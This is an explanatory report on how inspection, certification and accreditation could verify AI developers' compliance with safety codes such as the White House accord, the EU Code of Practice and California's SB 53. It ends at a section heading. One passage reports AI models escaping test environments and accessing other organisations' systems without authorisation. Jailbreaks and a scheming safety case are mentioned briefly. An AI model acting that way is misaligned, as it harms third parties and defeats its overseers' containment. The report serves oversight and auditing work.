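# Accreditation and Inspection of AI Systems: Verifying Compliance with a Code of Safe Conduct

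## What inspection, certification and accreditation mean for AI

Conformity assessment means showing whether something meets stated requirements. Governments and buyers have long relied on it for electrical goods, meat, children's products and buildings, and in recent years researchers and lawmakers have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence. An AI assessment may examine a powerful model, a product that contains it, or the company behind it. The requirements come from a code, which is any voluntary, contractual or legal document that sets out how a developer or deployer of powerful AI must behave. For example, a developer might promise in its code to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release, and an outsider then has to find out whether it did.

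Checking compliance with a code in a way that strangers can rely on takes several parties. Someone breaks the code into requirements precise enough to check. An inspector (in the broad sense of any person or body that examines a system or its developer) gathers evidence. Someone weighs that evidence and decides whether it shows that the requirements are met. An accreditation body vouches for the inspector, so that members of the public don't each have to assess the inspector themselves. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the US standards agency NIST, warn that omitting any one activity or doing it badly can sharply reduce how much anyone can rely on the whole process.

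The terms "inspection", "certification" and "accreditation" come from ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish jointly. Its second edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), grew out of terms for certifying manufactured goods. But its list of what can be assessed is broad enough to cover AI, since it includes products, services, systems, data, designs, claims and organisations.

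### Testing, inspection, audit, certification, accreditation

Carnahan and Phelps use a coffee pot as an example. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element won't give a buyer confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however carefully a laboratory applies it. If the standard covers both, five activities can apply to the pot, and the same five have counterparts for AI.

| Activity | For the coffee pot | For AI |
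|---|---|---|
| Testing | A laboratory measures how much current leaks from the casing | A laboratory puts a fixed set of harmful requests to a model and counts the refusals |
| Inspection | An expert opens a pot and compares the wiring with the design | An expert examines a system's filters and logs and judges them against the code |
| Audit | An auditor goes through the factory's records | An auditor goes through a developer's records to see whether it followed its own release procedure |
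| Certification | An independent body states in writing that the pot meets the standard | An independent body states in writing that the system or company meets the requirements |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body attests that the laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial | An accreditation body attests the same of whoever examines the AI |

American workplaces already depend on a chain like this. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires products used at work to meet safety requirements, and private bodies that it recognises as Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories examine them. To be recognised, these laboratories must comply with ISO/IEC 17025 (the competence standard for laboratories), ISO/IEC 17065 (the standard for product certifiers) and OSHA's own policies. OSHA continues to audit the laboratories once they are recognised.

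A test produces a measurement, such as 970 refusals out of 1,000 requests. The laboratory's job is to report that figure, and whether it is high enough depends on the requirement. An inspector also judges conformity, and ISO/IEC allow professional judgement to settle it where a requirement is general. This latitude is useful for AI codes, which contain plenty of general language. However, Carnahan and Phelps describe inspection as more subjective than testing, and they add that its result generally holds only for the items inspected or the batch they came from.

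Of the five words, "audit" varies most in meaning. For ISO/IEC, it means obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively against requirements set in advance. Writers on AI tend to mean something much broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a thorough outside check on whether a frontier developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and conduct meet the standards that apply, made with secure access to information the company doesn't publish. It counts general-purpose systems as "frontier" if they are no more than a year behind the best. An audit this broad would include tests and inspections, and might or might not end in a certificate.

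Accreditation applies only to the bodies that check AI models, not to the models themselves. A vendor who advertises an "accredited" model has either misused the word or means that an accredited body examined it.

A certificate does not guarantee that anyone has vouched for its issuer. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, states that only accredited third parties may certify. The ISO/IEC definition requires only that a third party issue the statement. An AI company could therefore hold a genuine certificate from a body whose competence nobody has examined, so a customer should ask who accredited the issuer and for which activities.

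Accreditors also need to be checked. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. They also review one another through international groups. ISO and UNIDO's *The Conformity Assessment Toolbox*, a handbook for developing countries, names two of these groups. One of them, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and its archived pages, such as IAF's *UNIDO* (2019), now carry a notice with a link to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

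### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify testing as first-party when a manufacturer tests its own coffee pot. When a hotel chain tests a sample before ordering ten thousand, the testing is second-party, because the chain has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The manufacturer's written assurance is called a "declaration", and only a third party's assurance counts as certification.

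Under the notes to these definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work, so a developer does not obtain a third-party assessment merely by paying an outside firm. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers typically grant outsiders access through bespoke contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. The more of this a developer controls, the closer the work comes to self-assessment.

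ISO/IEC classify regulators that implement consumer-protection law as second parties because they represent users. On that reading, a government institute that tests a model before release may also be a second party, and its approval would not strictly be a certificate. Such testing can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that found safety problems, which developers then fixed.

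Self-declaration also has a respectable history. Carnahan and Phelps say that it generally suits cases where nonconformity would do little harm, where penalties deter bad products, or where someone can take those products off the market. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, calls for independent testing of children's products. A frontier developer under a purely voluntary code seems a poor candidate for self-declaration, because the possible harms are large, the code carries no legal penalty, and withdrawal works only in part. A company can switch off a model that it hosts, but it cannot recall weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once it has published them.

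Kuch and Kirmes describe two routes for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, one through the provider's own declaration and the other through a notified body, a third party that a government has designated for the task. While the Act was still a draft, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, called for stronger safeguards around assessments based on internal checks.

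Brundage and colleagues concede that a company can see far more of its own systems than outsiders usually can. They argue for outside inspection because of the incentives insiders face. A safety team may come under pressure to narrow its scope or sign off early as a launch date approaches, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Both access and independence matter, because an outside inspector who sees only the public product may know too little to reach a verdict, while a well-informed employee may not be free to report what they find.

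### From requirement to verdict

ISO/IEC divide an assessment into functions, and the output of each is used in the next. A code might, for example, require a developer's chat assistant to refuse requests for working malware.

The first step is *selection*, in which the inspector chooses the requirement to check, the version of the assistant to examine, the sample of requests and the method. ISO and UNIDO point out that a very general requirement, such as that a product pose no unacceptable safety risks, needs to be spelled out in more detail before anyone can assess it meaningfully. They also urge caution in applying a standard written for metal pipes to plastic ones. Similarly, a test designed for a chatbot may miss what the same model does once it can run code.

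*Determination* means gathering evidence. For the malware clause, an inspector could run the sample of requests, examine the design of the filters, and review records of past failures. Testing, inspection and audit all belong to this stage, and an assessment can combine them.

The next stage is *review*, in which someone checks whether the selection and evidence-gathering were suitable, adequate and effective. For example, they may ask whether the sample included requests in languages other than English, and whether the inspector examined the version the public uses. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the work goes back a stage.

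The *decision* is a conclusion that the evidence has, or has not, demonstrated fulfilment of the requirement. A developer that follows its code of conduct can therefore still get a negative decision if it kept no records or refused the inspector access. The ISO and UNIDO handbook, which follows an older edition of the vocabulary, has no separate stage for the decision; the 2020 edition added a definition for it.

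*Attestation* is the step after a positive decision, when the responsible body issues a statement of conformity with a stated scope. ISO/IEC add that this assurance is not by itself a legal guarantee.

*Surveillance* repeats some of these activities to keep the statement valid, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw the statement if the object no longer conforms. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples from suppliers or the market, examine them, and report their findings every year. ISO and UNIDO treat surveillance as something to add where needed. AI will nearly always need it, because developers change models and the software around them so often that, Brundage and colleagues estimate, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

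### Model, product, deployment, organisation

The question "Is this AI safe?" can refer to at least four things: the *model*, which is the trained network itself; the *product* that a company builds on it, such as a coding assistant, with its instructions, filters and tools; the *deployment*, which is that product in use in a particular place, such as a hospital, with particular users; and the *organisation* that develops or runs the system.

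Kuch and Kirmes match the assessment method to what is being assessed. For an organisation, they choose an audit. For a model, they list testing, inspection and validation. They use "validation" to mean checking a claim about how the model will perform in its intended use. For the complete system, including its data, software and hardware, they choose certification with surveillance.

A verdict on one of the four does not settle the others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole by one part. A product built on a model that passes every laboratory test may be more dangerous than the model itself, because access to tools can significantly extend what the model is able to do. It may also be safer, because a filter catches what the model lets through. A customer can't determine which is true from the model's test results.

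Evidence that a product is safe is also weaker evidence that a particular deployment of it is safe. Carnahan and Phelps mention an excellent appliance whose plug appears to fit the outlet but raises the risk of fire. Similarly, an assistant that does well as a general writing aid may be a hazard when nurses use it to check doses. Brundage and colleagues therefore want sector-specific and deployment-level assessments in addition to any audit of the developer.

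A sound product is weak evidence of a sound organisation. Thieves might be able to copy the model from the company's servers, or staff might be using a more capable, unreleased model with fewer safeguards. Testing the public product would not reveal either problem.

The opposite error, inferring that a system is safe because the company behind it is well run, is probably more tempting, because certificates for organisations already exist. They are usually based on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) states that conformity with this standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes standards for managing an organisation from the assessment of a product.

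Kuch and Kirmes put more weight on management-system certificates. They think the general procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, but that agreed measures and test methods for properties such as bias and robustness are missing. Until those exist, they argue, certification of the management system is "the only trust anchor available" for complex models whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict, because good management at least monitors the conditions of use and partly restricts a model's inputs and outputs. This is a fair argument about what evidence is available, but evidence about a company's procedures is still not a finding about its model.

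Although the verdicts don't transfer from one object to another, they do depend on one another. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model or system. The third-party route in the AI Act assesses more than one object for a similar reason. As Kuch and Kirmes describe it, the notified body audits the provider's quality management system and also inspects the AI system's technical documentation.

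### How auditing came to AI developers

The idea of auditing AI developers took shape in 2020, when Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors proposed ways to make developers' claims verifiable. A year later, Mökander and colleagues based their definition of auditing on that work but extended it beyond its focus on organisations, arguing that audits of people, organisational units and technical systems complement one another. They also saw the draft AI Act as a plan for a Europe-wide auditing ecosystem, but criticised it for leaving vague concepts that someone would have to translate into verifiable criteria. In 2022, papers by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and others examined the auditors themselves, including who should give them access and who should accredit them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then applied the ISO vocabulary to AI in *Artificial Intelligence*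 (2024), and in early 2026 Brundage and colleagues called for an accreditation programme for frontier auditors and an "auditor of auditors" to oversee them.

The question became pressing on 3 December 2026, when the White House published commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies made these commitments under a voluntary accord, which Mascellino (2026) reported in September in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

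## The codes that powerful AI is now held to

An auditor that Google hires this month will first have to work out which rules to check. Google has signed both the White House accord and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It also publishes its own safety framework and is large enough to fall under California's law on frontier AI. These documents cover many of the same subjects, but they differ in what happens to a company that breaks them and in whether an outsider could show that it had.

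### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's December statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both publish safety frameworks, did not sign.

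The accord followed a series of incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments during tests.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". In the first layer, each company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls must cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. The second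 layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and any problems are fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law and agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. But The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the accord is unclear about what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

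The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to Stan, each company agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement as committing the companies only to "aim to" have the board committee hold its first meeting by the end of January. The News International reports that the committee must meet by then.

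It is easy to check whether a company has met a deadline, such as signing a contract with an auditor by 31 December. Checking the layers themselves is much harder, mainly because the test is whether they operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer designs a filter to stop only the crudest requests for help with a cyberattack, and the filter stops exactly those, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended. How useful the audits are will therefore depend heavily on the minimum standards due in January, which each company sets for itself. Companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before those standards have to exist, and the accord does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor.

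The clause about hacking is the most concrete part of the first layer. If a model breaks into someone else's system, that is strong evidence that the controls were inadequate, even if the company's documents describe them as adequate. A year with no reported break-ins isn't strong evidence that the controls worked, because an intrusion might have gone unnoticed.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code is also voluntary, but it is tied to a law, the AI Act, which imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Following the Code is one way for providers to show that they have met those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

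Two of the code's three chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, is the relevant one here. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. It covers the models but not the products built on them.

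The chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a safety and security framework. It then applies the framework to each model by identifying and analysing the systemic risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, and adding safeguards against misuse and theft. It sends the results in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The remaining commitments cover responsibility for risk within the company, reports of serious incidents, and record-keeping.

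METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates such a framework for an imaginary developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew it mainly from the Code. Its headings include updates to model reports and "promotion of a healthy risk culture". An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a developer has updated a report, but two competent inspectors could still disagree about the company's risk culture after a month there.

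A similar difficulty comes from the phrase "state of the art". In the chapter, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk (European Commission, 2025). This keeps the Code current as methods improve, but an inspector has to establish what the state of the art was on the day the developer made its decision.

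The Code's main provision on outside evaluation is Appendix 3.5. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, it requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A signatory is exempt if its model is comparably safe to another that has already passed, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

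The second exception is fairly easy to check, because a real search leaves a record of letters and refusals. The first needs more care, because benchmarks are part of the test. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, whether a model counts as "similarly safe" depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Two models with similar scores could still differ in ways the benchmarks don't measure, such as how easily a user can get past a refusal.

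The Code also covers what evaluators get to see. The Future of Life Institute's summary mentions a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, which is more specific than anything in the White House accord. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A developer and an evaluator could both read the appendix in good faith and still disagree about how much access the developer must give.

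These evaluators test only the model. Checking whether the developer has kept its other commitments is the AI Office's job. The European Commission has said that for signatories it will focus enforcement on monitoring adherence to the Code. It offers this as a reason to sign, since companies get more predictability and less paperwork.

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, who said that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and complained of legal uncertainties. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in another way.

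Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. Its options include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement begins only in August 2027.

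### Developers' own safety frameworks

Both the EU Code and the American state laws rely on safety frameworks, which the companies invented for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It usually centers on if-then promises. For example, if a model becomes capable enough to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will add specified safeguards before releasing it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish such frameworks. Twelve did, but six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not when researchers checked.

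Those researchers, Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework never mentioned the matter, to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

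Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are less bad than they sound, because the criteria were deliberately ambitious and AI risk management is a much younger discipline than aviation risk management. A fairer comparison may be the 54% that a company would score by copying the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Every company in the study could therefore improve a good deal by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

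The totals matter less to an inspector than the fact that the frameworks are most precise about procedure and far less precise about results. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or higher for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and the best frameworks state who decides and on what basis. But eight companies scored 10% or below for giving numbers for the capabilities that would trigger action, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining the amount. No company specified a measurable level of protection, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). An inspector could readily confirm that the right executive signed the right report before a launch, but would have little basis for judging whether the safeguards were strong enough.

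Some exceptions show that precise language is possible. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but the point of disagreement would be clear.

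The findings on audit show the same preference for procedure. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, but external audit was more common. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for promising third-party reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50% because it requires outsiders to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but does not commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework.

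Anthropic's limit means that a reviewer could find the company fully compliant while its safeguards were failing. The limit is also fairly honest, because a reviewer can't judge outcomes unless the framework states which outcomes it requires, and few frameworks do. Another finding was that none of the twelve companies committed to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This omission is harder to defend, because a company could give evaluators good access and then suppress a damning report without breaking its framework.

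The study has limits. SaferAI, which carried it out, also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall and got the top mark for external audit. Anthropic's scores are based on the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Graders also differ in what they reward. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas a rival scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted things like published safety research.

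The main limitation of a score is that it measures only what a company has written down. A careless developer with a well-drafted document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that outsiders can't tell the two developers apart without independent auditing.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. These are developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach.

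Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares these laws with a draft federal bill that closely follows them. A framework has to cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk and its mitigations, the security of its model weights, its internal governance, and its internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year, publish any material change within 30 days, and publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. California gives the developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours.

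The deadlines and the duty to publish are very easy to check, but how well an inspector can check the duty to follow the framework depends on how precisely the framework is written. Under SB 53 a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a company has promised to keep risk at an "acceptable" level, a prosecutor would have to prove that the risk was unacceptable by a standard the company never stated.

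Fining developers for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. A promise to test every model each quarter is much easier to break than a promise to test "as appropriate". The laws partly counter this by listing the subjects that a framework must cover. The duty to publish changes should also help, since it at least lets outsiders see a change and object to it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification.

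Neither law requires an outside audit. Developers' transparency reports cover the involvement of third parties, but a developer could apparently comply by reporting that there was none. Illinois's SB 315 makes independent audits compulsory from 2028. All three laws could lose their force, because the draft federal bill would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

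### The case for voluntary codes, and against

The best argument for voluntary codes is that nobody yet knows which rules to make compulsory. Tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly, and a legislature that wrote today's tests into law might force companies to keep running them long after they stopped being informative. Stelling and colleagues criticise discretionary wording at length, but accept that it may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty. A voluntary promise also makes it harder for other companies to say that something can't be done. Once G42 has committed to annual external audits, a larger and richer competitor will struggle to call them impractical.

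Voluntary codes can be quick, too. Companies that signed the White House accord had about three months to hire auditors, whereas enforcement began more than a year after the EU Code was published. Voluntary codes can also lead to law. The frameworks that California now requires began as promises made in Seoul. Amodei, who signed the White House accord for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, seemed more satisfied with it and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

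However, companies have already broken promises of this kind with few consequences. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Some frameworks also let companies weaken their own commitments. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. That reasoning may be sound for a single company, but if every company adopts it, they could all lower their safeguards to match the least careful developer.

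Companies can also choose which codes to sign. Meta signed the White House accord, which has no regulator behind it, after turning down the EU Code, which does. Meta said it objected to the Code's scope and legal uncertainties, so this doesn't prove that it was choosing the weaker commitment on purpose, but a system of voluntary codes does nothing to stop companies from doing so.

On this record, voluntary codes look useful for discovering what a good requirement would be, but weak as the only protection against a developer that finds the requirement inconvenient. Legal force is also not enough without independent checks on compliance. The current codes don't combine the two. The accord, which is the least legally binding, calls for an external auditor, while the California and New York laws carry fines but don't call for one.

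| Code | How binding | What it covers | How precise | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with no stated penalty | The developer's controls over its frontier models | Low for the controls, which need only work "as intended"; high for most of the deadlines | An external auditor or evaluator, with no deadline for finishing |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Office monitors signatories' adherence and can enforce the Act behind it | General-purpose models with systemic risk, and the developer's process for managing that risk | Mixed: detailed on process, open-ended on "appropriate" access and the "state of the art" | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions; the AI Office monitors the rest |
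| Developers' own frameworks | Voluntary unless a law requires them | The developer's decisions about its own models | Fairly high on who decides; low on how much risk is too much | Varies from annual external audits to nothing |
| California SB 53 | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers and their frameworks | High for publication and incident reports; otherwise as precise as the framework | No audit required |
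| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers and their frameworks | Much as in California, with a shorter deadline for incident reports | No audit required |

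## Turning a clause into a testable requirement

An inspector can't check most of these clauses as written. A phrase such as "robust internal controls" leaves too much to each inspector's judgement, and laws have the same weakness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a specification), points out that duties in laws such as the EU's AI Act function as specifications although nobody wrote them that way, and that audit practice varies as a result.

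Somebody has to rewrite the clause before it can be tested. Whoever does so will settle questions that the signatories left open, such as how much failure is acceptable, so they should do it openly and before seeing any test results.

### The seven decisions

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, study how to audit whether AI systems keep working when conditions change. They say a claim must specify a system, a behaviour, a set of conditions and an acceptance criterion before anyone can assess it. One of their examples is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the test images contain a stated amount of random noise. A classifier that passes this test may still fail in fog, so a claim that specified no conditions would go far beyond the evidence.

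An inspector who works from a safety code has three more decisions to make: how to measure the behaviour, which evidence to accept, and what to do with a borderline result. Suppose a developer has promised "adequate safeguards against jailbreaks". One way to fill in all seven, with invented numbers, is this:

| Decision | For the jailbreak clause |
|---|---|
| Object | One numbered version of the chat assistant, with its filters, as a paying customer reaches it |
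| Property | The assistant gives no working help with breaking into computers |
| Operating conditions | Skilled testers have 40 hours each and may use any published jailbreak, in five languages |
| Measure | The share of 1,000 harmful requests that get a usable answer |
| Threshold | Below 1% |
| Evidence accepted | Tests that the inspector runs or watches; the developer's own results are background only |
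| Decision rule | Pass only if the share is below 1% after allowing for sampling error; start again if the developer changes the filters midway |

The threshold is the number people will argue about, but it means little without the other six. A developer could easily meet the same 1% threshold if each tester had only ten minutes and wrote only in English.

A sensible threshold for a safeguard also depends on what the model could do without it. Letting 1% of jailbreaks through may be tolerable for a model that can barely write a script but reckless for one that can carry out a whole intrusion. Stelling and colleagues look for paired thresholds, so that when a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of protection must reach another. They also want each threshold to include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly.

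A requirement is useless if the inspector can't get the evidence it calls for, so the decision about evidence has to take access into account. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can and can't verify, examines governance instruments by recording what each one requires, what evidence it accepts and how much access that evidence assumes. Singapore's AI Verify does well here because companies run a set of tests and fill in a questionnaire, and a third party can review both and repeat the tests without seeing inside the model.

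Owotogbe and colleagues then asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for the audits themselves, drawn from 74 studies. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners also prompted a 44th requirement, on components that somebody else controls, which are easy to forget when defining the object of an audit. An assistant may depend on another company's search tool, for example, and change when that company updates it. The survey measured only whether practitioners liked the requirements, and nobody has yet shown that audits built on them catch more failures.

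### Two inspectors, one set of evidence

Two competent inspectors can test whether a requirement is precise enough by applying it separately to the same evidence and then comparing their verdicts.

Simple agreement can flatter a bad requirement. Say two inspectors judge whether a developer responded "promptly" to each of 40 incidents. Each calls 36 responses prompt and four slow, and their verdicts match on 36 of the 40. That is 90% agreement, but they agree on only two of the slow responses, which are the ones that matter. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two inspectors who handed out 90% passes at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so:

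κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.44, a developer's result depends a good deal on who does the inspection.

The next step is to find which of the seven decisions caused the split. If the inspectors interpreted "promptly" differently, replacing it with "within 24 hours of the first alert" should bring them closer, and the remaining disputes will be about what counts as an alert. A new pair of inspectors should test the new wording, because the first pair now know each other's views.

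The inspectors have to record their verdicts before they discuss them. Stelling and colleagues instead kept revising their scores until disagreements were minimal. That is a reasonable way to produce a scorecard, but it doesn't show how much two people scoring independently would have disagreed. The team acknowledges that the line between a commitment that is "partially addressed" (25%) and one that is "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always clear.

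### Making vague words precise

To be testable, a clause that says "regularly" should specify a fixed interval, a triggering event, or preferably both. Naver does both by promising to evaluate its models every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. The trigger matters more when developers have monthly releases, because a quarterly test could miss two of them.

A filter may be adequate against a bored teenager but useless against a well-funded criminal group. A clause that requires an "adequate" filter is therefore incomplete until the inspector specifies the attacker and the tolerable failure rate, which can then replace the word "adequate".

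An inspector can test a clause that prohibits "severe harm" only if "severe" is defined in measurable terms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed a Google DeepMind argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause "severe harm". DeepMind's paper did not define the term, and the company had said elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers answered that, until society does, the developer has to say what it means by the term. They defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

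Stelling and colleagues observe that a company with no explicit limit on risk still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. They accept that the limit need not be a number. A company could describe a scenario it is determined to prevent, and an inspector could add a few worked cases on each side of the limit.

A clause that says only that a developer "may consider" pausing cannot be made into a testable requirement, because the developer complies whatever it does. The inspector should report that the clause contains no duty, instead of inventing one.

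Someone still has to choose the numbers. Brundage and colleagues find that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists for auditing frontier AI. They want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and pass marks, rather than only confirm whatever the company decided to measure. But two auditors may then set different marks, which would make their results hard to compare. The White House accord already has this problem, since each company is writing its own minimum standards for January. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump has spoken of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". A body like that could at least set common definitions. Until someone does, the auditor should write the requirements, and the developer should be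 able to comment on them but not veto them.

### Prescriptive, performance-based and process-based requirements

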